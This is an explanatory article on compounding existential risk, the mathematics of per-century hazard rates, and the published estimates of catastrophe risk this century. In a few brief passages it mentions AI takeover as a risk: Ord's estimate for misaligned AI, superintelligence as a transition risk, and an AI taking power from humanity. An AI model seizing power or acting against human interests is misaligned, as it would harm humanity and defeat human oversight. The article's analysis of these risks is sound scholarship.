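# Compounding catastrophe risk and the case for permanent safeguards

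## What is the argument for permanent safeguards?

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Even if the chance of one is small in any single century, the cumulative chance grows with each century and may come close to certainty over a long enough future. Some writers conclude that humanity needs safeguards that never lapse. A safeguard here is any rule, institution or technical system meant to keep the risk of catastrophe low, such as a treaty against biological weapons or an inspectorate for dangerous laboratories. The argument for making safeguards permanent draws on moral philosophy, elementary probability and guesses about technology and politics over spans far longer than recorded history, and people who accept one part of it often reject another.

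In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) counts three ways in which humanity could lose its whole potential: extinction, a permanent worldwide collapse of civilisation, and a dystopia so stable that nobody can ever escape it. A war that killed nine people in ten would be an unprecedented horror, but it would not count if the survivors' descendants rebuilt civilisation.

Two measures of risk recur in this literature. The per-century risk, written *r*, is the chance that an existential catastrophe happens in a given century if none has happened before. Statisticians call this a hazard rate. The cumulative risk is the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time within a stated period. If *r* is 1% in every century, the cumulative risk is a little under 10% over a thousand years and about 63% over ten thousand years.

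Ord calls the goal existential security, meaning "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". He asks for a very low risk this century and a gradually lower one over later centuries, so that the total over all time stays small. He considers zero risk an impossible target.

The world can survive a crisis without being secure, as an episode that Ord recounts from the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 shows. An American warship was dropping warning charges on the Soviet submarine B-59, whose captain had lost radio contact and thought that war might already have begun. He ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. The political officer consented, which would have been enough to fire it on any of the other three submarines in the flotilla. The launch was prevented because the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard B-59 and refused.

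The time of perils is the hypothesis that risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives a limited period. The post-peril risk is the risk per century after that period. For example, the risk might be 20% in each of the next two centuries and 0.1% in every century after them.

### Where the ideas came from

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). Sagan imagines a sequence of events that may have happened on many planets. Life forms slowly, intelligence evolves, and the intelligent creatures invent technology and discover laws of nature that let them save or take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations then "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and come through safely, while others, less lucky or less prudent, perish. Sagan makes survival depend on limits, which are a kind of safeguard, and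 partly on luck. He leaves open whether a civilisation could drop its limits after passing through its time of perils or would be safe only for as long as it kept them.

Just before this passage, Sagan notes that CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, date from the 1920s and 1930s, but scientists discovered only in 1974 that they attack the ozone layer. A worldwide ban on making them began to take effect some fifteen years later. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, but by Sagan's reckoning nobody understood the global consequences of a thermonuclear war until 1983. He infers that humanity has probably not yet discovered other dangers of its own making, some of them perhaps worse. His own preferred insurance was to settle other worlds, so that a disaster on one would leave the rest untouched.

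The British moral philosopher Derek Parfit gave the main reason for caring so much about extinction. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared a war that kills ninety-nine per cent of the world's people with a war that kills everyone. According to *High risk, low reward* by David Thorstad, a philosopher critical of much of this literature, Parfit held that the second war would be many times worse, although it kills only slightly more people, because it also prevents an immense number of future lives. Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote that if humanity acts wisely in these centuries, it will survive its "most dangerous and decisive period".

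The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill (2020) points out in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that Parfit asserted this claim in his published work without arguing for it. Parfit's only argument for it, in a 2015 talk, was that people will be less vulnerable once they have spread to other planets. MacAskill thinks it quite unlikely that the present is the most influential time in history, though he grants that there are strong arguments for thinking this century unusual.

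Ord combines Sagan's picture with Parfit's valuation. He opens the first chapter of *The Precipice* with Sagan's passage and compares the present danger with the time humanity might have. Mammal species typically last about a million years, and the Earth will stay habitable for roughly a billion, or ten million centuries. Because existential catastrophes "allow no second chances", Ord writes, humanity has to build institutions that will prevent even one of them across its whole future. He distinguishes preserving humanity's potential, which means getting out of immediate danger, from protecting it, which means establishing "lasting safeguards". He likens the first to fighting the latest fire and the second to making sure that fire never again poses a serious threat.

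### The four premises

These ideas combine into an argument with four premises:

1. Any fixed per-century risk, however small, compounds to near-certain catastrophe.
2. The risk will not fall far enough without lasting protection.
3. Humanity can build lasting protection.
4. Lasting protection would remove more risk than it creates.

The conclusion is that humanity should entrench its safeguards, which means deliberately making them very hard or impossible to change.

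Premise 1 follows from arithmetic. At a constant risk *r* per century, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. But the premise assumes that the risk is fixed. The main challenge to this assumption comes from Ord, who points out that a risk that keeps falling each century need never add up to near-certainty. He sees compounding as a reason to keep reducing the risk, and does not treat catastrophe as inevitable.

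The time of perils hypothesis can support either side of the empirical question of whether risk will fall far enough without lasting protection. If risk drops because people grow rich, spread across the planets, or run out of dangerous things to invent, a permanent safeguard would add little. If it drops only because people set limits on themselves, as Sagan's survivors do, it will stay low only as long as those limits last. The most direct challenge to premise 2 comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic model, in which a society that grows wealthier spends enough on safety to drive existential risk towards zero, provided it allocates its resources well.

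The argument for safeguards also depends on such a fall in risk. MacAskill observes that if the risk of extinction stays high indefinitely, humanity cannot expect a very long future anyway, so the reason for thinking it enormously valuable to reduce that risk no longer holds. Both sides therefore agree that the risk must fall if the long future is to matter as much as Parfit thought, but they disagree about what would lower it and keep it low.

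Thorstad is the main critic of the claim that humanity can build lasting protection. In *High risk, low reward*, he allows that international institutions founded now might last several centuries, but finds it much less plausible that they or their successors will still be reducing risk millions of years from now. His doubt matters because Ord uses such a long timescale. An institution that reduced risk for a thousand years would be a remarkable success by ordinary standards, but it would have covered only a millionth of the Earth's habitable future.

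Thorstad also objects that protection can create risk, and gives asteroid defence as an example. A device that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. He reports that Ord and others who think existential risk is high consider research into such devices a bad idea, because mining companies and armies would probably use them too. A second objection draws on Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent dystopia. An authority strong enough to enforce a prohibition in every country and every century could also, in the wrong hands, maintain such a dystopia.

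Premises 3 and 4 are therefore in tension. The features that make a safeguard likely to last, such as wide reach, independence from current politics and resistance to repeal, also make it harder to remove if it proves mistaken or somebody seizes it. Answering Thorstad's doubt about durability with a sturdier safeguard makes potential harm a more pressing concern. A weak, easily abolished agency raises few fears of tyranny, but there is little reason to expect it to last ten thousand years.

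### Three senses of "permanent"

Someone who accepts all four premises may still hesitate over the conclusion, because "permanent" can mean three things. It can mean a lasting outcome, where risk stays low; a lasting function, where someone always does the protective job by whatever means suit the time; or a fixed rule that nobody can ever change.

A city's protection against fire shows the difference between a lasting outcome, a lasting function and a fixed rule. Sagan remarks that hundreds of thousands of years after people first domesticated fire, every city in the world still keeps firefighters waiting for the next blaze. The lasting outcome would be that the city never burns down, and the lasting function is that a crew is always on call. A fixed rule would be something like a clause in the city's charter that no later council could amend, requiring each station to keep a horse-drawn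 pump. Fire services have lasted while almost everything about them changed, including the equipment, the building codes and who pays for them. A city bound by that clause would be worse protected today because it would still have to keep outdated equipment.

Premise 1 concerns only the lasting outcome. The compounding depends only on the value of *r* in each century, so it doesn't directly support any particular institution or law. Humanity could have the lasting outcome without a permanent safeguard if *r* fell steadily for reasons unrelated to policy, and it would still face ruin under an unchangeable rule that guarded against the wrong danger. To justify entrenchment, an advocate also has to show that risk will stay low only if some rule can never change, which is the disputed claim.

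The argument for making safeguards permanent is that people can repeal any rule they can amend. If there is some chance each century that a generation grows careless or decides the protection is too burdensome, the chance of the safeguard lapsing compounds over time, just as the chance of catastrophe does. A safeguard with a 1% chance per century of lapsing is more likely than not to lapse at least once within ten thousand years. Later people might restore it, but an existential catastrophe could happen during a single lapse, and nobody would then be in a position to restore anything. On this reasoning, the only way to remove this risk is to make the rule impossible to change.

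The case against a fixed rule starts from our ignorance of future dangers. Nobody listing technologies to forbid in 1930 would have included CFCs, and a list that later generations could not amend would have left them off for good. Ord's account of protection fits a lasting function much better than a fixed rule, because he says people need not foresee every future risk now. He says it is enough to set humanity on a course where it takes new risks seriously from their onset.

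In one respect, however, the comparison with a fire service makes the case for institutions that can revise their own rules look stronger than it is. Cities have improved their fire codes largely by having fires and studying what went wrong. Ord stresses that existential risks call for foresight where people would normally rely on trial and error, since the first full-scale error is also the last. Supporters of revisable institutions have to explain how the people running them would learn without trial and error, from near misses like the one aboard the submarine B-59 and from dangers that have so far been only theoretical.

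## Does a fixed risk per century make catastrophe certain?

The claim that any fixed per-century risk compounds to near-certain catastrophe rests on the formula for surviving *n* centuries at a constant risk *r*:

S(*n*) = (1 − *r*)ⁿ

Each century multiplies the chance by another 1 − *r*, because a humanity that gets through one century faces the same odds in the next. How quickly the chance shrinks depends on *r*. At one in six, which is Ord's estimate for the coming century, and at three lower risks, the chances of survival are as follows:

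| Risk per century | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 16% | 1 in 83 million | about 1 in 10⁷⁹² |
| 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | about 1 in 4 × 10⁴³ |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 0.0045% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 36.8% |

The claim therefore needs to specify a length of time. At 0.01% per century, humanity has a better than one-in-three chance of lasting a million years, so catastrophe within that time is not near-certain. For small risks, (1 − *r*)ⁿ is very close to e^(−*rn*), where e is about 2.718, so the chance of survival falls to one half after roughly 0.69/*r* centuries. That is about 6,900 years at 1% and about 693,000 years at 0.01%. Catastrophe becomes close to certain only when the number of centuries is several times 1/*r*.

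The same rule shows how low the risk must be for a civilisation to have a given chance of surviving a chosen span. A 50% chance of surviving the Earth's ten million habitable centuries requires a per-century risk of about 0.69 divided by ten million, or 1 in 14 million. A 90% chance requires about 1 in 95 million.

Under a constant risk, the time a civilisation has left does not depend on how long it has already survived. Ord (2023) calls the resulting distribution of lifespans memoryless in *The Lindy Effect*, a paper on why some things that have already lasted a long time can be expected to last longer still. A civilisation that had survived a million years at 1% per century would have the same prospects as it had on the first day.

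Species may face something like a fixed risk of extinction. Zliobaite (2024) describes the Law of Constant Extinction, proposed by the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen, which holds that a species in a given ecological context is equally likely to die out in the next interval regardless of how long it has existed. The usual explanation is that its rivals keep adapting, so its surroundings get worse at a roughly constant rate however well it adapts. This is weak evidence about humanity, because Van Valen's law describes whole groups of species, and because humanity makes many of its own dangers and can act on them, which gives its risk more ways to rise or fall.

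### When the risk changes from century to century

If the risk differs between centuries, the chance of survival is the product of the separate chances, (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)(1 − *r*₃) and so on. Statisticians usually write this in continuous time. The hazard *h*(*t*) is the rate at which catastrophe threatens at moment *t*, given survival until then, and the chance of surviving to time *t* is

S(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ *h*(*u*) d*u*)

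where exp(*x*) means eˣ and the integral is the area under the hazard curve, or the total hazard so far. A century with risk *r* adds −ln(1 − *r*) to that total. A single century at one in six adds 0.182, as much as 182 centuries at 0.1%. One dangerous century can therefore use up as much of a civilisation's prospects as eighteen thousand quiet years.

Surviving for ever is possible exactly when the total hazard stays finite over an unlimited future. If the total grows without limit, S(*t*) tends to zero and catastrophe is certain in the end. Ord notes in a footnote that the standard definition of a hazard rate excludes a finite total, because statisticians normally assume that everything ends, but that the mathematics extends easily to things that may not. For survival to remain possible, the risks in each century, *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on, must add up to a finite sum, and none of them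 may equal 1.

Humanity's chance of survival depends heavily on how fast the risk falls. If the risk starts at one in six and halves every century (1/6, 1/12, 1/24 and so on), the risks add up to only 1/3, and multiplying the survival chances for each century gives a 70% chance of lasting indefinitely. Nearly all the danger comes in the first ten centuries, so the chance of lasting a billion years is almost the same as the chance of lasting a thousand.

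In the other future, the risk in century *k* is (1/6)/*k*, which gives 1/6, 1/12, 1/18, 1/24 and so on. It also falls towards zero, reaching 1 in 60,000 after a million years. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, so the total hazard does too, and the chance of surviving for ever is zero. The chance of surviving *n* centuries falls very slowly, though. It is close to 0.89 × *n*^(−1/6), so the time has to grow 64-fold for the chance to halve, and after a million years it is still about 19%. Cook (2012), in *The Lindy effect*, identifies this form of hazard, a constant divided by the elapsed time, with the Pareto distribution, and contrasts its thick tail with the thinner tails of atomic decay and human lifetimes.

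Ord gives a gentler case in *The Precipice*, in which the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth of itself each century. Survival in these futures compares with survival at a fixed one in six as follows:

| Risk | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6, fixed | 16% | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1/6, then divided by the number of the century | 60% | 19% | 6% | 0 |
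| 1/6, halving each century | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1%, falling by a tenth each century | 94% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Political scientists and mathematicians had worked on the same problem during the Cold War. In *The Probability of Nuclear War*, Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) modelled a yearly probability of war that starts at some level and may fall over time. They found that if it falls by the same proportion every year, the eventual probability of war stays below 1 whatever the starting level. The eventual probability is 1 if the yearly risk never falls, and also if the proportional reduction itself shrinks at a constant rate. In that last case, the risk falls every year but levels off above zero. For example, a yearly risk of 1% that people cut by 10%, then by 5%, then by 2.5% and so on will settle at about 0.81%, which makes war certain eventually.

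The condition also applies to safeguards. Let the residual risk *q* be the per-century risk of catastrophe that remains while a safeguard works. A safeguard that never lapsed but left *q* fixed at 0.1% would give humanity a 0.0045% chance of lasting a million years. If the future has no end, a permanent safeguard also has to keep improving, fast enough for the remaining risks to have a finite sum. This is a problem for a rule that nobody can change, unless the residual risk falls for reasons unrelated to the rule.

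### How much a finite future requires

Perhaps nothing physical lasts for ever, in which case an infinite future is only a mathematical limit. If a civilisation will end anyway after *N* centuries, because the stars die or its planet becomes uninhabitable, its cumulative risk can stay low even if the risk per century, *r*, never falls, as long as *N* × *r* is small. A constant risk of one in a billion per century over the Earth's ten million habitable centuries gives a cumulative risk of about 1%, which would satisfy most people who want existential security.

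The time of perils hypothesis therefore depends on the later risk being very low relative to the length of the future. If the risk is 20% in each of the next two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving those two centuries but only a 0.003% chance of lasting a million years. If the later risk is instead one in 100 million per century, the chance of lasting a billion years is about 58%. A fall in risk from 20% to 0.1% would seem like a great success to people living through it, but on Ord's timescale it would only postpone catastrophe, by about a thousand centuries on average.

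### When nobody knows the rate

The survival table treats each rate as known, but none of them is. Averaging the rates one considers possible and compounding that average can give a result that is wrong by a very large factor.

Suppose someone is 90% confident that the risk is 1% per century and 10% confident that it is almost zero. Humanity will almost certainly not survive a million years in the first case and almost certainly will in the second, so they should put its chance of survival close to 10%. Compounding their average risk of 0.9%, a rate they don't believe is the true one, would instead give a chance of about 1 in 10³⁹. The correct procedure is to compound each possible rate separately and then average the results.

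Ord explains why the two procedures give different answers. Each possible rate is constant, but the longer humanity survives, the more evidence an observer has against the high rates. In the 90/10 example, the expected risk for the next century starts at 0.9%. It falls to 0.77% after ten thousand years of survival and to 0.06% after fifty thousand, because by then the observer should be 94% confident of living in the safe world. The world itself has not become safer. Ord compares it to an atom of unknown half-life, whose estimated durability rises the longer it survives, though the atom does not change.

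He also works out a smoother case, in which every constant hazard between zero and some maximum *K* is equally likely. Averaging the survival curves gives

S(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*Kt*))/(*Kt*)

which approaches 1/(*Kt*) for long periods. If *K* is 20% per century, the average hazard is 10%. Compounded over a million years, a known hazard of 10% would leave a chance of about 1 in 10⁴³⁴. With the uncertainty included, the chance is 1 in 2,000. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, had reached a closely related result while studying why experimental subjects do not discount delayed rewards at a steady exponential rate. Their choices fit a hazard that falls as the delay grows, and uncertainty about a constant hazard can produce exactly that pattern.

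Forecasts of survival can differ greatly depending on whether we average the possible risk rates or the survival chances they imply. According to the online essay *Extinction risk and longtermism*, the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, put the chance of extinction at 0.1% per year. At that rate, the chance of surviving ten thousand years is less than one in 22,000, which the essay calls intuitively much too low. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought Stern's figure was at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible should put the chance of surviving ten thousand years at about 18%, the average of the survival chances at the two rates. Compounding the average rate instead gives 0.4%.

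*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* applies the point to nuclear war. If a forecaster's 1% per year expresses uncertainty about the underlying rate, the years are not like tosses of a coin with a known bias. In one simple model, where the possible rates average 1% but lower ones get considerable weight, the chance of war within a century is 50%, compared with 63% for a rate known to be 1%. One commenter on the post inferred that many published long-range estimates are probably too high, because people may have extrapolated them from short-range ones.

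But averaging over rates greatly improves the odds of a long future only if some credence goes to rates very close to zero. Ord notes that if the rate is certainly above some minimum, however small, the survival curve eventually returns to ordinary exponential decline. In the 90/10 example, if the safer world has a risk of 0.1% per century rather than almost none, the chance of surviving a million years drops from 10% to about 1 in 220,000. The chance of surviving that long therefore depends almost entirely on the 10% credence in the safer world and on how low the risk is there.

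That 10% does not come from a calculation. *Extinction risk and longtermism* proposes a probability of five or ten per cent that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why five and not 0.5 or 50, the reply was that the number was a subjective judgement, although 0.5% seemed too low. The essay also quotes Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability of surviving a billion years. That warning is reasonable, but it does not help in choosing between 10% and 0.5%, which lead to survival chances that differ by a factor of twenty.

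### When centuries are not alike

Multiplying the survival chances for each century gives the chance of surviving them all, even if the centuries are not independent, provided that each *r* is the risk in a century given survival of the earlier ones. Without independence, however, this conditional risk cannot be assumed to stay the same from century to century.

Some dangers arise only once. *Extinction risk and longtermism* distinguishes risks that persist for as long as people are exposed to them, such as nuclear war and asteroid strikes, from transition risks, a concept it credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt. Its example of a transition risk is artificial superintelligence, which might kill everyone when it first appears but need not pose the same danger in every later century. Other risks depend on a fact that nobody yet knows. If there is a 10% chance that some technology is inherently fatal,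 its first use will reveal whether it is, so the risk over all time is 10%. Compounding 10% per century would count the same uncertainty repeatedly. Ten separate inventions with a 5% risk each would leave about a 60% chance of survival, however many centuries passed between them.

This matters for the argument only if the list of such dangers is finite. *Universal Doomsday* (Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin, 2013) models civilisations that face an uncertain number of threats. If half of civilisations survive each threat and the expected number of threats is three, with larger numbers progressively less likely, the paper's formula gives a 40% chance of surviving them all (the paper prints 0.8, apparently by mistake). With exactly three threats the chance would be 12.5%, so here too uncertainty makes survival more likely.

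Gerig and colleagues then make an adjustment that can remove most of the gain. A civilisation that survives its early threats may go on to contain a billion times as many people as one that does not. Anyone alive now is among the early people of their civilisation, and on certain assumptions that is much more likely in a universe where most civilisations die young. Taking this into account reduces the 40% to about four in a million. The step relies on treating oneself as a random draw from all the people who actually exist. Drawing from everyone who might have existed cancels the effect, and the researchers disagree among themselves about which is right. The four in a million is too uncertain to rely on heavily, but it does show that an observer's uncertainty about the dangers ahead need not raise the odds of survival.

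Dependence between the risks in different centuries can also make catastrophe more likely. A war that civilisation survives might still destroy the institutions that control other dangers, and so raise the risk for centuries afterwards.

### Cumulative and per-century risk

The mathematics helps clarify what people mean when they talk of reducing existential risk by some amount. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023, published in *Ethics* in 2024), Thorstad argues that influential writers have confused cumulative risk with per-century risk, and that this confusion makes very large changes look small.

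Thorstad's main example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who supposes that a billion people live on the Earth at any time for another billion years, which makes about 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by "one-millionth of one percentage point", or 10⁻⁸, is worth at least a hundred million lives. The multiplication is correct if the reduction is in the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. But Thorstad points out that to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving those ten million centuries, humanity needs a constant per-century risk of no more than about 1.8 in a million. (He gives 1.6, but his formula yields 1.8.) Many of the writers he has in mind put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, so this seemingly negligible reduction would require cutting the risk about a hundred thousandfold and keeping it that low in every century.

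The value of reducing this century's risk depends on *s*, the chance of surviving the rest of the billion years if humanity survives this century. Cutting this century's risk alone by 10⁻⁸ adds 10⁻⁸ × *s* to the chance of surviving the whole period. If later centuries are safe, *s* is close to 1 and the two kinds of reduction are nearly the same size, so Bostrom's figure is roughly right. If every later century also carries a risk of one in six, *s* is a decimal point followed by nearly eight hundred thousand zeros, and the cut adds almost nothing to the chance of surviving the whole period.

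The dispute therefore depends on *s*, which Thorstad says little about because he deliberately discusses the time of perils hypothesis only briefly. His critics start there. In *x-risk agnosticism*, Richard Yetter Chappell grants that a constant, non-trivial risk would all but guarantee an early end, but he thinks it far from certain that the risk is constant, and that we should give some credence to futures in which it falls to a sustainable level. With a 10% credence in such a future, *s* is about 10% and Bostrom's figure shrinks by a factor of ten, a much smaller correction than Thorstad's argument suggests. This reply works only for someone who actually has that 10% credence. Thorstad has good reason to ask writers to state which risk they mean, because a claim about cumulative risk can otherwise rely on an unargued belief about later centuries.

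His other complaint builds on his doubt that institutions founded now will still be reducing risk in millions of years. He argues that people alive now have little control over such distant risks, so it makes more sense to study the risks of nearby centuries. The probability of surviving the Earth's habitable future is a product of ten million factors, one for each century. A safeguard that lasts three centuries and has no later effects changes three of them. To change the rest, it would have to keep working or alter how later people protect themselves.

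## How high is the risk now, and what do the estimates say about later centuries?

The best-known estimates of existential risk all concern the first of those ten million factors, the chance of surviving this century. They come from surveys, a forecasting tournament and individual judgement, and they put the risk at anywhere from under 1% to about 20%.

### Estimates for this century

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%, with most of the risk coming from technologies that were new or did not yet exist. The poll was informal, its respondents had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophe, and it is now mainly of historical interest.

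Ord's 2020 estimate of one in six is his own judgement after reviewing the science of each danger. It covers the next hundred years and every kind of existential catastrophe, not only extinction. He put the risk at 1 in 10 from AI whose aims conflict with humanity's, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes together. He offered these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

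In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord gave no new numbers because he had rounded his earlier estimates so coarsely that none had moved far. He thought the climate risk had fallen, the nuclear risk had risen, and the evidence on pandemics and AI was mixed. One of his reasons about AI is now out of date. He noted that language models were not inherently agents, systems that act on their own to pursue goals, though he expected that people could build agents out of them, as companies have since done.

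Ord's estimate of the risk from climate change fell for two reasons. Countries had kept their emissions well below the worst projected path, which lowered the risk itself. Climate scientists had also narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which showed that extreme outcomes had been less likely all along. Because an estimate can fall without the risk itself falling, a series of falling estimates is weak evidence that the world is getting safer.

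The most systematic attempt to estimate these risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022 and described by the Forecasting Research Institute in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. About half of its 169 participants were experts on particular dangers or on existential risk in general, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range prediction. Clancy (2024) explains in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that participants forecast alone, then debated within their own group, then in mixed groups, and could revise their answers at each stage. Because no one could be rewarded after an extinction for having predicted it, the organisers rewarded accurate answers to questions due in 2024 and 2030 and accurate guesses of what other participants would say.

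The median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, they gave 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The superforecasters gave engineered pathogens only a 0.01% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and nuclear war 0.074%. Ord's estimate for pandemics, 1 in 30, is more than three hundred times theirs, and he ranked pandemics above nuclear war. His definition of catastrophe is wider, but that can explain only part of the gap.

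Disagreements of this size affect policy. Clancy, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether faster science is worth the risk of engineered pandemics. He calculates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, faster science is harmful on the experts' figures if we value the long-run future at more than a hundred years of present welfare. On the superforecasters' figures, it is harmful only if we value that future far more highly. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but regards the tournament as the best evidence available on either side.

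Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change the forecasts of either the experts or the superforecasters. Participants who gave a high risk for one danger tended to do the same for others, which suggests that their answers reflected their general outlook as well as their knowledge of each hazard. The expert sample was also unusual, because about 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

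The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Readers of the announcement disagreed about the cause, because the odds version may also have shown people more examples of very rare events. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about such probabilities. That is plausible, but even a far smaller effect could be much larger than the difference between 1% and 6%.

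By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in hydrogen production and carbon capture. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk, so the scores do not show whether 1% or 6% is nearer the truth. The errors about AI weaken any low estimate that relied on slow progress, although faster progress does not necessarily mean greater danger.

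Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had identified the underlying difficulty in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Feedback on accuracy comes slowly, and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?* goes further and rejects all the existing aggregate forecasts as unreliable, partly because nobody has good data on whether people who predict the near future well also predict the distant future well.

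The newest figure comes from an informal comment MacAskill made in May 2026 on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), an online essay about people who give great weight to the far future. He estimated a chance of under 1% that an event by 2100 would permanently prevent life from Earth from spreading to the stars. He reasoned that an AI that took power from humanity would itself spread, and that if a pandemic killed everyone, another species capable of technology would probably evolve while the Earth remained habitable. He also thought it more than 50% likely that some event by 2100 would meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation. MacAskill's estimate does not contradict Ord's one in six, because Ord counts a takeover by hostile AI as an existential catastrophe.

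| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference poll, 2008 | Extinction | To 2100 | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 1 in 6 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 1% |
| MacAskill, 2026 | Life from Earth never reaches the stars | To 2100 | Under 1% |

### What humanity's past survival rules out

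For natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, the evidence is much better. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use how long humans have survived to estimate an upper limit on the extinction rate, assuming that the rate has been constant. Fossils of anatomically modern humans in Ethiopia are about 200,000 years old. If the rate were 1 in 87,000 per year, humans would have had a one in ten chance of surviving that long, and if it were 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been one in a million. The researchers conclude that the true rate is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

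A longer record gives a tighter bound. Converted into risk per century, the limits are as follows:

| Record of survival | Probably below | Almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (Ethiopian fossils) | 1 in 870 | 1 in 145 |
| 315,000 years (Moroccan fossil) | 1 in 1,370 | 1 in 228 |
| 588,000 years (split from Neanderthals) | 1 in 2,550 | 1 in 426 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 1,450 |

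Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural causes lies just below the strictest of these bounds. The bounds are based on how likely humanity would have been to survive this long at each rate. Calculating the probability that the actual rate lies below a bound also requires a prior view of which rates are plausible.

One objection is that only survivors can do the calculation. If science takes a long time to develop, any species that dates its own fossils will find a long record, however dangerous its past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by adding a random waiting time before early humans could make such observations. In the simplest model, the effect is small even if the expected wait is billions of years. The looser bound, based on a 200,000-year record, rises from 1 in 87,000 per year to about 1 in 53,000. The effect is small because, under a high extinction rate, the few survivors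 would mostly be those who developed science unusually fast, and they would have short histories.

The bias becomes severe only if science takes a nearly fixed time of almost 200,000 years to develop, in which case the survival record would carry no information about the rate. The researchers find such a fixed timescale implausible, since some African communities were making art and advanced tools by 164,000 years ago, more than a hundred thousand years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. They also checked the bound against evidence that does not depend on human survival. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record of mammals and the frequency of large asteroid impacts are consistent with a low natural rate.

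This method cannot bound the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens, because it covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over the period of survival. Humans have been exposed to nuclear war for only 81 of their 200,000 years, even counting from 1945, and the same calculation for 81 years excludes only rates above about 2.8% per year, or 94% per century. Modern conditions can also amplify old dangers. Air travel can now spread a natural disease, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack.

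Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, though they call this far more speculative. They illustrate it with John F. Kennedy's judgement that the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk in 1962 alone would have been more than four times their most cautious upper bound on the yearly natural risk. This comparison depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which is an assumption.

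### One century and all the later ones

A forecast that puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 6% does not imply any particular risk in the twenty-third century, but the argument for permanent safeguards depends on the level at which risk settles over thousands of centuries. Using the superforecasters' estimate instead of the experts' raises the chance of surviving this century from 94% to 99%. If later risk is the same in both cases, this makes survival over any longer period only about 1.05 times as likely. The assumed level of later risk has a much larger effect. If risk falls to one in 100 million per century after the present period of danger, the chance of surviving the following million years is about 22,000 times what it would be at 0.1% per century.

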